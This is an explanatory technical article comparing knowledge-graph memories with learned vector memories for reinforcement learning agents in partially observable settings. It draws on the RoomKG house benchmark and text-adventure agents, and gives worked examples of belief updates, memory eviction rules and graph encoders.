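# Knowledge graphs as the state and memory of reinforcement learning agents, compared with numeric embeddings

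## Why an agent needs a memory, and two forms it can take

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In many tasks the agent senses only part of its surroundings at a time, so it needs a memory of earlier moments. Designers build that memory in two main ways. One is a knowledge graph, a set of short facts, such as (key, in, chest), that a person can read. The other is an array of numbers that a neural network learns to write and use, but that a person can't interpret at first sight. Researchers who favour the graph usually say that it makes an agent easier to understand. Judging that claim requires knowing fairly exactly what each memory holds, which a small task shows better than a general description.

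### A house with 49 rooms

In *Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory in a Partially Observable Environment*, Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez (2024) built a simulated house that their later papers call RoomKG. The house is a seven-by-seven grid of named rooms. Eighteen objects, including a bed and a desk, stay in place. Eighteen others, with first names such as Sarah and David, move between rooms by fixed rules, and 36 inner walls open and close on a schedule. At each of 100 steps, the agent receives a short description of its current room and a question such as "where is Sarah?". It answers with the name of a room, then moves north, east, south or west, or stays put.

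The standard vocabulary of the field fits this house easily. The *state* is the full condition of the house at one moment: where everyone and everything is, and which walls are closed. The *observation* is the part that reaches the agent, which here means its own room, the open ways out and the objects in the room, five or six facts in all. An *action* is an answer together with a move. The *reward* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and learning means changing that rule so that the expected sum of rewards goes up:

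$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1} \,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, $T$ the number of steps, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ the average over the ways an episode can go under that policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a right answer ten steps from now is worth $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, times as much as one now.

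The *value* of a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward. It can differ a good deal from the immediate reward. For example, walking into an unvisited room earns no immediate reward, but the agent may see someone there and so answer a later question correctly.

### What the agent cannot see

If the agent could observe the whole state, it would need no memory. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the two cases side by side. In a Markov decision process the agent always has the current state, and the next state and reward depend only on that state and the action. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ then obeys

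$$V_\pi(s) = R(s, \pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s, \pi(s), s')\, V_\pi(s')$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the action that the policy picks in $s$, $R$ is the expected immediate reward, and $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Nothing from the past appears in the equation. A *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) has the same states, actions and rewards, but the agent receives only an observation, which may look the same in many different states.

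RoomKG is of this second kind. It has 36 objects in 49 rooms, so the average room holds fewer than one object, and most questions concern something out of sight. Suppose the agent is in the attic when the question about Sarah comes. In one episode it passed her in the kitchen ten steps ago, in another it passed her in the study, and she has not moved since. The observation in the attic is the same in both episodes, so a policy that uses only the current observation must treat them alike, and a fixed answer will be wrong in at least one. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point about a robot in an office building, which would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Some randomness in its choices helps a little, since a fixed response can trap the robot in a loop, but they conclude that effective behaviour requires memory of past actions and observations.

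What would a perfect memory contain? In theory, a *belief state*: a probability for every possible state of the world, given everything the agent has done and observed. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the agent computes its new belief $b'$ from the old belief $b$ by

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o) \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum is the predicted probability that the action led to $s'$. Multiplying it by $O(s', a, o)$, the probability of observing $o$ on arrival in $s'$, shifts weight towards the states that fit the observation. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

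Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with four squares in a row. The goal is square 3, and the other squares look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that hits an end wall stays put. At the start, the agent is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for the four squares. After another move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent has seen only blank squares, but it now has good reason to think it is at the eastern end.

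A correctly computed belief state is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that no further detail about the past would improve the agent's estimate of the present. It also records how uncertain the agent is, which a single best guess would not, so the agent can tell when it would be worth gathering more information.

An exact belief state is hard to use in the house. Kim and colleagues give a coarse upper bound of more than $6.6 \times 10^{33}$ on the number of states, far too many for a table of probabilities. The update also requires $T$ and $O$, and a learning agent does not usually start with either. Practical memories are therefore compressed substitutes. *Neuro-Symbolic Meta-Policies for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory under Partial Observability* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2026) uses a bounded summary of past observations as the memory and does not claim that it is an exact belief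 state. *Short-Term-to-Long-Term Memory Transfer for Knowledge Graphs under Partial Observability* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2026) uses the term "belief-like".

### Three observations as a list of facts

The table shows a simplified part of an episode in which the agent starts in the kitchen and walks east twice. The last column is for the numeric memory described later.

| Step | Facts in the observation | Hidden vector after the step |
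|---|---|---|
| 1 | (agent, at_location, kitchen), (sarah, at_location, kitchen), (kitchen, east, hallway) | (0.66, 0.29) |
| 2 | (agent, at_location, hallway), (hallway, west, kitchen), (hallway, east, study) | (−0.15, 0.84) |
| 3 | (agent, at_location, study), (desk, at_location, study), (study, west, hallway) | (0.07, 0.93) |

Each fact is a *triple*: a head, a relation and a tail. The simplest graph memory keeps all nine. When the question about Sarah comes at step 11, the agent searches for triples that match (sarah, at_location, ?) and finds the kitchen, as a person with the same list could.

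The nine triples form a graph because they share entities. The kitchen is one node, linked to Sarah by one triple and to the hallway by two others, so the agent can also work out a route from the study back to where it saw her. *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024) defines a *knowledge graph* as a set of entities, a set of relations and a set of triples over them, with the entities as nodes and the relations as labelled, directed edges. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) note that the definition remains contentious and use a broader one, which covers any graph of data meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world. The first definition is usually enough for an agent's memory.

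A *schema* defines what kinds of node and edge a graph may have. *Knowledge Graphs in Practice* (2023) compares it to a blueprint that covers node types, edge types, properties and constraints. In RoomKG the nodes are rooms, objects, walls and the agent, and the edges are the four compass directions and at_location. A graph limited to these types could not record that Sarah is asleep. Hogan and colleagues note that a graph's maintainers can postpone defining a schema and let the data grow first, which is one attraction of graphs over conventional databases. An agent's designer has less freedom to postpone it, at least where fixed rules for answering and moving depend on particular relations.

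W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), the draft standard behind RoomKG's data format, treats the relation in a triple as holding between two things. "Sarah gave David the key" involves three, so a graph can express it only indirectly, for instance with an extra node for the act of giving. Missing knowledge is simpler to represent, since the graph leaves out the edge. The list above has no triple about David because the agent has not met him, so it would be a mistake to infer that he is not in the house.

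Another problem is that a graph in the W3C sense is a static snapshot. The nine triples come from three different moments, so together they place the agent in the kitchen, the hallway and the study at once. Kim and colleagues deal with this by attaching notes to each stored triple, recording when the agent added it, when it last used it, and how often it has recalled it. Because the triples record what the agent saw in the past, it still needs a rule for using these notes to infer what is true now. In their example, the memory at step 12 holds one triple that puts Sarah in the living room, added at step 4 and used often since, and another that puts her in the kitchen, added at step 10. Preferring the newest triple gives the answer "kitchen", while preferring the most used gives "living room". If Sarah moved recently, only "kitchen" is right.

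A plain triple is either in a knowledge graph or not, whereas a belief state might give the kitchen a probability of 0.6 and the living room 0.4. *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas, 2021) describes a knowledge graph as a place where an agent can track its belief about a partly hidden game world, which is reasonable in a loose sense of "belief".

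### The same observations as a vector

A *recurrent neural network* keeps no list. It holds one array of numbers, the *hidden vector*, and overwrites it at every step. In its simplest form the update is

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$ in numeric form, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden vector from the step before, and $h_t$ is the new one. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ hold the network's weights, which training sets and which then stay the same at every step. $W$ determines how the old memory carries over, $U$ how the new observation enters, and $b$ is a constant offset. The function $\tanh$ squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1.

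The vectors in the table come from a toy network with two hidden numbers and arbitrary, untrained weights:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad U = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b = 0$$

Suppose the three observations are encoded as $x_1 = (1, 0)$, $x_2 = (0, 1)$ and $x_3 = (1, 1)$, and the memory starts at zero. Step 1 gives $\tanh(0.8)$ and $\tanh(0.3)$, or about 0.66 and 0.29. At step 2 the first entry is $\tanh(0.5 \times 0.66 - 0.3 \times 0.29 - 0.4)$, about −0.15. After step 3 the entire memory is (0.07, 0.93).

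Seeing Sarah in the kitchen shifts both numbers in the final hidden vector slightly, and this effect is mixed with those of the hallway and the study. If the kitchen had been empty and $x_1$ had been (0, 0), the same arithmetic would have ended at about (0.00, 0.91). To answer a question about where Sarah is, the agent passes the hidden vector and the question through further learned weights, which produce a score for each room. Real networks have many more hidden numbers, and the common LSTM (long short-term memory) design adds learned gates that control how much of the old memory to keep, but the observations are still mixed together. The vector also stays the same size however long the episode lasts, while a list of triples grows until it reaches a limit and some have to be removed.

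The numbers are no longer arbitrary once the network has been trained. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of actions and measured how much information their hidden vectors shared with the true belief state. During training, the shared information grew for the parts of the state that mattered to good decisions and shrank for the parts that did not. So a hidden vector can come to hold much of the information in a belief state without being designed to. Detecting this required a statistical comparison with separately computed beliefs, though, because nobody could have seen it by inspecting the vector alone.

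The neural agents in RoomKG vary this slightly by keeping a queue of recent observations, with each triple already converted to numbers. An LSTM or a Transformer (the network type behind current language models) turns the queue into a vector, which the agent uses to pick its answer and its move.

### Three uses of the word "embedding"

An *embedding* is a list of learned numbers that represents something else. The term causes confusion in this field because embeddings can represent different things, and the consequences for a human reader depend on which.

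An embedding can represent the agent's history. The hidden vector above does this. It serves as the agent's memory, and the agent keeps no more readable record of that history.

An embedding can represent a single node of a graph. In *A Machine with Short-Term, Episodic, and Semantic Memory Systems* (Kim, Cochez and colleagues, 2023), which used an earlier and simpler version of the house, an agent answered questions such as "Where is Alice's laptop?" from stored facts with timestamps. The network that decided whether to keep or forget each new fact could not take words as input, so the agent looked up a learned vector of 32 numbers for each entity, joined the vectors of each fact, and passed the resulting sequence to an LSTM. The more recent RoomKG agents use a graph encoder, a network that computes each node's vector partly from its neighbours. An agent with a graph memory may therefore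 also make its decisions from embeddings, but unlike an agent with a purely numeric memory, it keeps the triples, which people can inspect.

An agent's memory can also be text. Many systems built on language models store passages in ordinary language, compute a vector for each, and fetch the passages whose vectors are closest to the current question's vector. The vector serves as an index entry, and the memory is still text that anyone can read.

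The comparison with knowledge graphs mainly concerns the first of these, the vector that replaces a record of the past. Kim and colleagues describe a memory of numeric embeddings as harder to interpret than a graph of triples, and in the later paper they call the internal state of their neural agents "an opaque vector". Both remarks are plausible, but they come from people who build graph memories, and neither paper tests them on human readers. A triple such as (sarah, at_location, kitchen) is easy to read, but it is less clear how much it helps a person understand why the agent then walked north, or what the agent loses when everything it remembers has to fit into triples.

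## How an agent builds and updates a graph of its world

The nine triples from the kitchen, the hallway and the study were a finished list. A working agent has to produce such a list itself and keep it usable while the world changes. At every step it turns the new observation into triples, merges them with the stored graph, deals with facts that contradict each other, and deletes something if the memory is over its limit. With $M_t$ for the memory after step $t$, $o_t$ for the observation and $K$ for the largest number of entries the memory can hold, the loop is

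$$M_t = \text{evict}_K\big(\text{merge}(M_{t-1},\ \text{extract}(o_t))\big)$$

Contradictions have no separate term here because designers handle them at different points. Some agents remove an old fact when a new one contradicts it. Others store both and choose between them when answering a question.

### The loop in RoomKG

In RoomKG, the extraction step is trivial because the observations are already triples. In *A Neurosymbolic Benchmark for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory in Partially Observable Environments*, Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez wanted to test long-term memory without mixing in errors of perception. In the run they illustrate, the memory at step 0 consists of five triples. One gives the agent's location, three link its room to neighbouring rooms, and one links the room to a "wall" node, which marks a blocked direction.

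Everything in the house follows fixed rules. Each moving object has a fixed ranking of the four compass directions and staying put, and at every step it makes the highest-ranked move that no wall blocks. Each inner wall follows a repeating pattern. Two walls with patterns of four and six steps, for example, return to the same combination of positions every 12 steps, the least common multiple, and the whole house eventually repeats in the same way. An agent that knew all these rules could predict where the moving objects would be. But the triples record only what the agent saw, so it has to guess where they are now from past sightings.

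A new triple first enters a short-term memory with the current step attached. If the agent keeps it, the triple moves to long-term memory and carries the three annotations mentioned earlier, named *time_added*, *last_accessed* and *num_recalled*.

The annotations complicate merging a little. A second sighting of the desk in the study adds nothing to a plain set of triples, but with annotations it becomes a separate entry because it happened at a different time. In the published pictures of the agent's memory, many edges are marked with a 2 or 3, the number of annotated memories that share that triple. The capacity limit applies to entries, so repeated sightings can take up space that other facts could have used.

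### Two locations for Sarah

These annotations are enough to work the earlier Sarah example in full. In *Neuro-Symbolic Meta-Policies*, Kim and colleagues suppose that the memory holds three facts at step 12:

| Stored fact | time_added | last_accessed | num_recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (sarah, at_location, living) | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| (sarah, at_location, kitchen) | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| (floorlamp, at_location, attic) | 2 | 9 | 3 |

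To answer "where is sarah?", the agent finds the two matching triples and picks the one with the higher value of a chosen annotation. Under the *most-recently-added* rule, it answers "kitchen", which has a value of 10 against 4 for "living" (the living room). Under the *most-recently-used* rule, it answers "living", with 11 against 10. It also answers "living" under the *most-frequently-used* rule, with 5 against 1. If Sarah has just moved to the kitchen, only the *most-recently-added* rule gives the right answer.

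Using a fact also changes its annotations, which can make a mistake persist. When the most-frequently-used rule retrieves the living-room fact, that fact's count rises from 5 to 6, while the kitchen fact stays at 1. Each later question about Sarah will get the same wrong answer and widen the gap between the two counts, unless the agent deletes the old fact or switches to another rule.

Now suppose that the memory has room for only three facts and a new one arrives. The agent has to delete one, and here too it has three rules to choose from:

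| Eviction rule | Annotation with the lowest value | Fact deleted |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | time_added (2) | floor lamp in the attic |
| Least recently used | last_accessed (9) | floor lamp in the attic |
| Least frequently used | num_recalled (1) | Sarah in the kitchen |

If Sarah has moved, the living-room fact is the only false one of the three, yet every rule keeps it. The first two rules delete the location of a lamp that never moves during the episode, and the third deletes the only correct record of Sarah. These errors come from the rules themselves, not their implementation. The rules were borrowed from computer caches, where stored items are usually valid and the only question is which ones the program will need again. They choose what to delete by age and use, which are at best indirect signs of whether a fact is true.

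A designer could instead make the agent delete an object's old location whenever it sees the object somewhere new. This would be safe in this house, because an object can be in only one room at a time. Until the memory fills up, it would also give the same answers as the most-recently-added rule. But the agent would need to know that at_location allows only one value per object, and a triple alone doesn't include that information. Other relations, such as "has", allow many values, since a room can have both a bed and a desk.

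For comparison, Kim and colleagues include an agent whose triples carry no annotations. With even less information to guide its choices, it picks at random among the matching locations and deletes triples at random when its memory is full.

One example does not show that the most-recently-added rule is best. There are 27 combinations of rules, from three ways to answer, three to delete and three similar ways to rank unexplored parts of the map. At a capacity of 512 entries, the combination that did best in training answered with the most-recently-used rule and deleted the least frequently used fact. That pair does worst in the Sarah example. Kim and colleagues suggest that this way of deleting helps to preserve facts that are repeatedly useful. It may, but the result is weak evidence about deletion, because an episode of 100 steps at five or six triples a step produces only 500 to 600 observed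 triples, so a memory of 512 entries fills up late in the episode, if at all. A network can also learn which rule to apply at each step, as the next section describes.

Even at this capacity, the graph remains far from complete. At step 50 of the illustrated run, it contained 43 of the 49 rooms, 14 of the 18 static objects and 5 of the 18 moving ones. By step 99, it contained all the rooms, 16 static objects and 6 moving ones. In the later paper, Kim and colleagues report the same final object counts for an agent with learned rule selection. They attribute the shortage of moving objects partly to the difficulty of seeing them again and partly to deletion once the memory is full. Deletion can't explain much of the shortage in the illustrated run, since most of it already existed at step 50, when the agent had observed only about 300 triples. The agent had probably not encountered most of the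 moving objects.

### Getting triples out of text

Most environments don't supply triples. Much of the early work on graph-building agents used text-adventure games, in which the program prints a description of a place and the player types commands such as "open window". In these games, the agent has to extract the facts from prose.

The first approach combined a general-purpose extraction tool with hand-written rules. *Playing Text-Adventure Games with Graph-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ammanabrolu and Riedl, 2018) used OpenIE, a Stanford program that extracts subject, relation and object phrases from sentences. OpenIE misses facts that any player would infer, so Ammanabrolu and Riedl added rules. One rule records that the current room has a northern exit when the text includes "There is an exit to the north". Another links each room to the items in it. A third uses the agent's movement,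 so after the agent goes east from the basement to the chamber, it stores the triple (chamber, east of, basement). In computer-generated games, the agent gained an average of 7.2 new triples per observation with ten rooms and 10.5 with twenty.

This agent resolves some contradictions when it writes to memory. After every action it deletes all relations attached to the node "you", which stands for the player, except those for the inventory. This prevents it from having two current locations, which was a problem with the plain list of nine triples. Other relations persist, so under the rules Ammanabrolu and Riedl state, an agent that picks up a lamp in the kitchen can end up with both (you, have, lamp) and (kitchen, has, lamp).

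Human-written games are less regular, and rules made for one game often fail in another. *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) therefore relaxes many of the rules and lets the agent test its guesses. The agent collects the nouns and adjectives in a description, tries the command "examine" on each, and keeps those the game accepts. This check is sensible, but it lets through some words that aren't objects. At the start of Zork1, a well-known game from the early 1980s, the player stands near a white house with a boarded front door and a small mailbox. The agent's list of objects there includes the door, the mailbox and the house, but also "boarded", "small", "front" and "white", and later in the published transcript it tries to "open white". These adjectives probably passed the test because games of this type often accept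 an adjective as shorthand for the thing it describes.

An agent can also build its graph by answering questions about its situation. In *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue*, Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues (2020) built an agent called Q*BERT around ALBERT, a small language model that can find the answer to a question in a passage. At each step, ALBERT answers questions about where the agent is, what objects are around it, what it is carrying and what attributes each object has. Fixed rules then turn the answers into triples. The researchers trained ALBERT beforehand on about 221,000 question-and-answer pairs from other games, taking the correct answers from the games' internal data.

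A published trace of five steps in Zork1 shows an agent updating its graph and the errors that result. The agent starts at a place called "West of House" and stores it as "west", which gives (you, in, west) and even (west, in, west). It walks round to the back of the house and opens a small window there. The graph now contains (windows, is, open), but "windows" is the node for the boarded-up windows on the north side. The window that the agent opened has a separate node, which doesn't change. One step later the agent is in the kitchen and the "open" fact has disappeared. The graph has gained (behind_house, in, kitchen), which reads as though the back yard were inside the kitchen. Apparently the graph uses "in" both for a direction of travel and for where something is. The kitchen description also mentions a sack and a bottle on the table, but neither is in the graph.

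These errors are easy to find because the memory consists of triples. A person can check the trace line by line against the game text, which would be impossible with a hidden vector. But readable triples can still be wrong, and a reader without the game text would have no particular reason to doubt that the windows on the north side were open.

A language model can also write the graph directly, without questions or assembly rules. In *Modeling Worlds in Text*, Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2021) trained a network of this kind, which reads the description and produces triples one word or name at a time. Its task is to predict the next graph from the current text, the current graph and the action taken. A follow-up, *Learning Knowledge Graph-based World Models of Textual Environments* (2021), uses the same data and task, with the available actions as an extra input. Osborne and colleagues also mention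 an agent by Adhikari and colleagues (2020) that learned to build and update its graph without being shown correct graphs.

### How accurate extraction has been

Q*BERT answered questions much more accurately in some games than in others. Ammanabrolu and colleagues tested it on nine games they had kept out of its training. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct text ranged from 8% in Deephome to 64% in Pentari, and was 40% in Zork1.

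Ammanabrolu and Riedl compared whole graphs. They took the true state of each game from its internal data and paired it with the text a player would see. This gave 24,198 training examples from 27 games and 7,836 test examples from nine other games. The table gives their results as percentages. "Exact match" is direct overlap with the true graph. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system extracted. A triple counts only if all three parts are right, whereas the word scores give credit for each correct part.

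| Method | Triples, exact match | Triples, F1 | Words, exact match | Words, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with OpenIE | 4.70 | 7.25 | 13.08 | 17.50 |
| Question answering | 32.78 | 35.48 | 53.58 | 55.74 |
| Direct generation | 14.29 | 15.54 | 18.80 | 19.96 |

Question answering did best overall, but it recovered only about a third of the triples. Its word scores are much higher than its triple scores, which suggests that it often found the right information but combined it incorrectly. Ammanabrolu and Riedl think over-extraction is part of the problem. When asked for the player's location at the start of Zork1, the system answers "open field west of a white house, with a boarded front door", but the correct name is "West of House". Direct generation can learn the short name, but it has to choose each element from about 7,000 possible names and relations, which is a harder task.

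The scores are low partly because the test requires facts that a player couldn't know. If the text mentions a locked chest and the true graph has a sword inside, a system that extracts only what the text contains will miss the sword and score lower. A system that generates graphs might guess it correctly. But in an agent's memory, the triple (sword, in, chest) looks the same whether the agent saw the sword or inferred it, so a person reading the memory can't tell evidence from conjecture unless a note records where the fact came from.

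These figures are for models from 2020 and 2021. A designer today would probably give a large language model the text, a list of permitted relations and perhaps the existing graph, and ask for the new triples. The old scores don't indicate how accurate that would be. Even with a better model, the text would still leave facts out, and the model would still have to name each thing consistently.

### What happens to errors over time

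Even a small error rate matters when an agent needs several facts together. Suppose that each extracted fact is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. A route through the house that depends on five facts is then wholly right with probability

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

and one that depends on ten facts is right with probability of about 0.60. So almost a quarter of five-fact routes would contain an error, although 19 out of 20 facts in the memory are correct.

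Real errors are not independent, which can help or hurt. The early text-game agents took the links between rooms from their own moves rather than from the game's text, so those links are probably more reliable than the table suggests. If the agent always calls West of House "west", every triple about that place has the wrong name, but the route through it still works because the mistake is consistent. But a single error, such as attaching "open" to the wrong window, could ruin any plan that involves entering the house.

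A fact can also be correct when the agent stores it and false later. In RoomKG this happens to the map as well as to the moving objects, since a passage that was open at step 5 may be closed at step 40. Better extraction would not help, because the agent needs some sign that the fact has expired. One such sign is absence, which a set of triples records poorly. If the agent returns to the living room and Sarah isn't there, the observation lists only what is in the room, so it contains no triple about her to merge. None of the three answer rules takes her absence into account, and two of them may go on answering "living". The belief update of Kaelbling and colleagues would handle this case directly by lowering the probability that Sarah is in the living room when the agent fails to see her there.

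Finally, the agent has to decide when two names refer to one thing. In Zork1 the player finds "a large egg encrusted with precious jewels" in a nest and, after taking it, carries "a jewel-encrusted egg". An agent that makes a node from each phrase will split its facts about the egg between two nodes. Even the reference graphs that Ammanabrolu and Riedl took from the games have this problem. One contains (you, have, cheaply-made sword) and (sword, is, equip). A person understands that the player is carrying something to equip, but a program that matches names exactly finds no connection between the two triples. Shortening every name to its main noun would fix this case, but it would merge different swords in a game that has two.

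RoomKG mostly avoids the issue by giving each thing a fixed name, although the names aren't all unique. In the published map of the house, "wardrobe" is both a room and a piece of furniture on the patio, and "wall" is both the marker for blocked directions and an object in the sauna. The rooms, objects, agent and wall marker should make 87 nodes, but the published graph of the same moment has 85, with one node for each shared name. This may be why Kim and colleagues count only 16 static objects in the memory of an agent that had visited every room. Sharing nodes probably does little harm to the answers, since answering a location question means following only at_location edges, and a room in this graph has none of its own.

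## How a policy uses the graph

When a question about Sarah arrives, the policy has to turn a few hundred triples from the graph into the name of a room and a direction to walk. Designers can write fixed rules for this, train a neural network, or combine the two. The table lists five designs, roughly in order of how much they rely on fixed rules.

| Design | What fixed rules decide | What a neural network decides |
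|---|---|---|
| Queries and graph search | The answer, the move and what to delete | Nothing |
| Choice among named rules | How to carry out each rule | Which rules to use at each step |
| Keep-or-drop decisions | The answer, the move and what to delete | Which new facts to store |
| Two-step hybrid policy | The particular action | The type of action |
| KG-A2C | Which objects a command may name | The command |

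### Queries and graph search

The symbolic agents that Kim and colleagues built for RoomKG contain no network. They treat each question as a database query in SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF graphs. Under the most-recently-used rule, the query for Sarah looks like this:

```
SELECT ?room WHERE {
  << :sarah :at_location ?room >> :last_accessed ?t .
}
ORDER BY DESC(?t) LIMIT 1
```

The second line matches every stored triple that places Sarah in a room and reads the time the agent last used it. The last line sorts the matches from latest to earliest and keeps the first. Replacing *last_accessed* with *time_added* or *num_recalled* gives the other two answer rules.

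To choose a move, the agent runs a *breadth-first search* over the rooms in its memory. The search checks all rooms one step away, then all rooms two steps away, and so on, so no unvisited room is closer than the first one it finds. The agent knows about rooms it hasn't visited because each observation names the neighbours of the current room. In the earlier three-step episode, the triple (hallway, east, study) added the study to the agent's memory before the agent had been there. From the hallway, the search finds the kitchen, which the agent has visited, and the study, which it hasn't, so the agent goes east. It takes only the first step of the path and plans again after the next observation.

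Because walls open and close, facts about the map can conflict, just as facts about Sarah can. The agent ranks conflicting facts by one of the annotations and then searches the resulting map, as Kim and colleagues describe in their paper on memory transfer.

Every answer, move and deletion follows from the stored triples and the rules, so a person with a copy of the memory could work out the same result by hand. The rules are also rigid. The agent heads for an unvisited room whatever the question, so it doesn't go back to check whether Sarah is still in the kitchen.

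The purely neural agents in the same benchmark choose the answer and the move together. With 49 possible answers and five moves, the network has to estimate a value for each of 245 combinations, except those that name a room the agent hasn't seen yet. "Kitchen, then north" and "kitchen, then east" are separate options, so when "kitchen" is right, the reward directly updates the value of only one of the five options that contain it.

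### Turning a graph into vectors

The other four designs all include a graph encoder. Most graph encoders work by *message passing*. Each node starts with a vector. In each round, every node receives a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages up and combines the sum with its own vector. After one round, a chest's vector reflects the key linked to it. After two rounds, it also reflects whatever else is linked to the key.

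The simplest common encoder is the *graph convolutional network*, or GCN. With a term for the node's own vector, one round is

$$h_v' = \text{ReLU}\Big(W_0 h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} W h_u\Big)$$

where $h_v$ is the current vector of node $v$, $h_v'$ is its new vector and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The matrices $W_0$ and $W$ hold learned weights, and the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

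Suppose the graph contains only the triple (key, in, chest). The key's vector starts as (1, 2) and the chest's as (3, 1). $W_0$ leaves a vector unchanged, and $W$ halves it. The chest's new vector is (3, 1) + (0.5, 1) = (3.5, 2). Messages usually travel in both directions along an edge, so the key also gets a new vector, (1, 2) + (1.5, 0.5) = (2.5, 2.5).

If the triple is (key, on, chest) instead, the new vectors are still (3.5, 2) and (2.5, 2.5), because the formula doesn't use the relation. Different weights or more rounds would not help, because every round starts from the same vectors in both graphs. A policy that receives only these vectors has to act identically in both situations, although the agent should open the chest in one and can simply take the key in the other. The agent in the attic had the same problem because it had no memory, but here the memory holds the right fact and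 the encoder discards it.

According to *Scaling R-GCN Training with Graph Summarization* (2022), this drawback is why researchers proposed the *relational graph convolutional network*, or R-GCN. Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, designed it to fill gaps in large databases, for example by inferring from a dancer's training at the Vaganova Academy that he had lived in Russia. It has a separate matrix $W_r$ for each relation $r$ and direction:

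$$h_v' = \text{ReLU}\Big(W_0 h_v + \sum_{r} \sum_{u \in N_r(v)} \frac{1}{c_{v,r}} W_r h_u\Big)$$

$N_r(v)$ contains only the neighbours that relation $r$ links to $v$. The constant $c_{v,r}$ is often the number of these neighbours, which makes the inner sum an average. In the example, the constant is 1, the matrix for "in" halves the key's vector as before, and the matrix for "on" swaps a vector's two numbers, turning (1, 2) into (2, 1).

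| Graph | Chest's new vector from the GCN | Chest's new vector from the R-GCN |
|---|---|---|
| (key, in, chest) | (3.5, 2) | (3.5, 2) |
| (key, on, chest) | (3.5, 2) | (5, 2) |

The R-GCN can therefore separate the two graphs, but only if training gives the two relations different matrices. It also has far more weights to learn. A database with 237 relations needs 474 matrices per round, one for each relation and direction, which is 121,344 weights if the vectors have 16 numbers. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that such a model can easily overfit rare relations. One of their remedies is to build every $W_r$ as a weighted mixture of a few shared matrices. With 20 shared matrices, the same database would need 14,600 weights.

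An R-GCN still ignores annotations. If someone exchanged the *time_added* values of Sarah's two locations, its output would stay the same. An encoder called StarE, which Galkin, Trivedi and colleagues (2020), in *Message Passing for Hyper-Relational Knowledge Graphs*, introduced, takes such notes into account. Their example is a fact that Albert Einstein studied at the University of Zurich, with notes that the degree was a doctorate and the subject physics. StarE represents the relation as a vector $h_r$, computes a second vector $h_q$ from all the notes on the triple, and can combine them as a weighted sum:

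$$\gamma(h_r, h_q) = \alpha h_r + (1-\alpha) h_q$$

The result becomes part of the message, so the same triple with different notes can produce different messages. The designer sets $\alpha$, which controls how much the notes count. Galkin and colleagues removed notes with numeric or date values when they built their own dataset. RoomKG's notes are all numbers, so StarE is used there for a somewhat different task from the one it was designed for.

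### A learned choice among named rules

In the Sarah example, the best answer rule depended on whether she had moved recently. The meta-policy of Kim and colleagues learns which rules to use at each step. An encoder turns the memory into vectors, and three small networks, called *heads*, each compute a weighted average of those vectors. One head chooses an answer rule, one an exploration rule, and one a deletion rule, each from three options. The answering head also receives an embedding of the question. Ordinary code then carries out the chosen rules.

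The heads learn by *Q-learning*, in which a network estimates the discounted reward that will follow each option. During training, an agent sometimes picks an option at random, and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. After each step, the training procedure moves the estimate for the chosen option towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $x'$ is the next input to the head, and $Q(x', a')$ is the estimated value of option $a'$ there. An older copy of the network supplies this last estimate, which keeps the target from shifting at every update.

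For the answering head, Kim and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0, so the target is just the immediate reward. Because a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each value estimates the probability that its rule will give the right answer. Suppose at step 12 the head gives most-recently-added 0.6, most-recently-used 0.4 and most-frequently-used 0.3. The agent then applies the most-recently-added rule, which returns "kitchen". The network never compares the kitchen with the living room directly, and the agent can't return a room that none of the three rules finds.

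Kim and colleagues justify a $\gamma$ of zero for the answering head by noting that an answer has little effect on the future beyond updating the annotations. But those updates can matter. In the earlier example, the most-frequently-used rule made its own mistake harder to correct, and training the answering head only on immediate reward does nothing to prevent this. The exploration and deletion heads use a positive $\gamma$, since entering a new room or deleting a fact can increase reward only through later answers.

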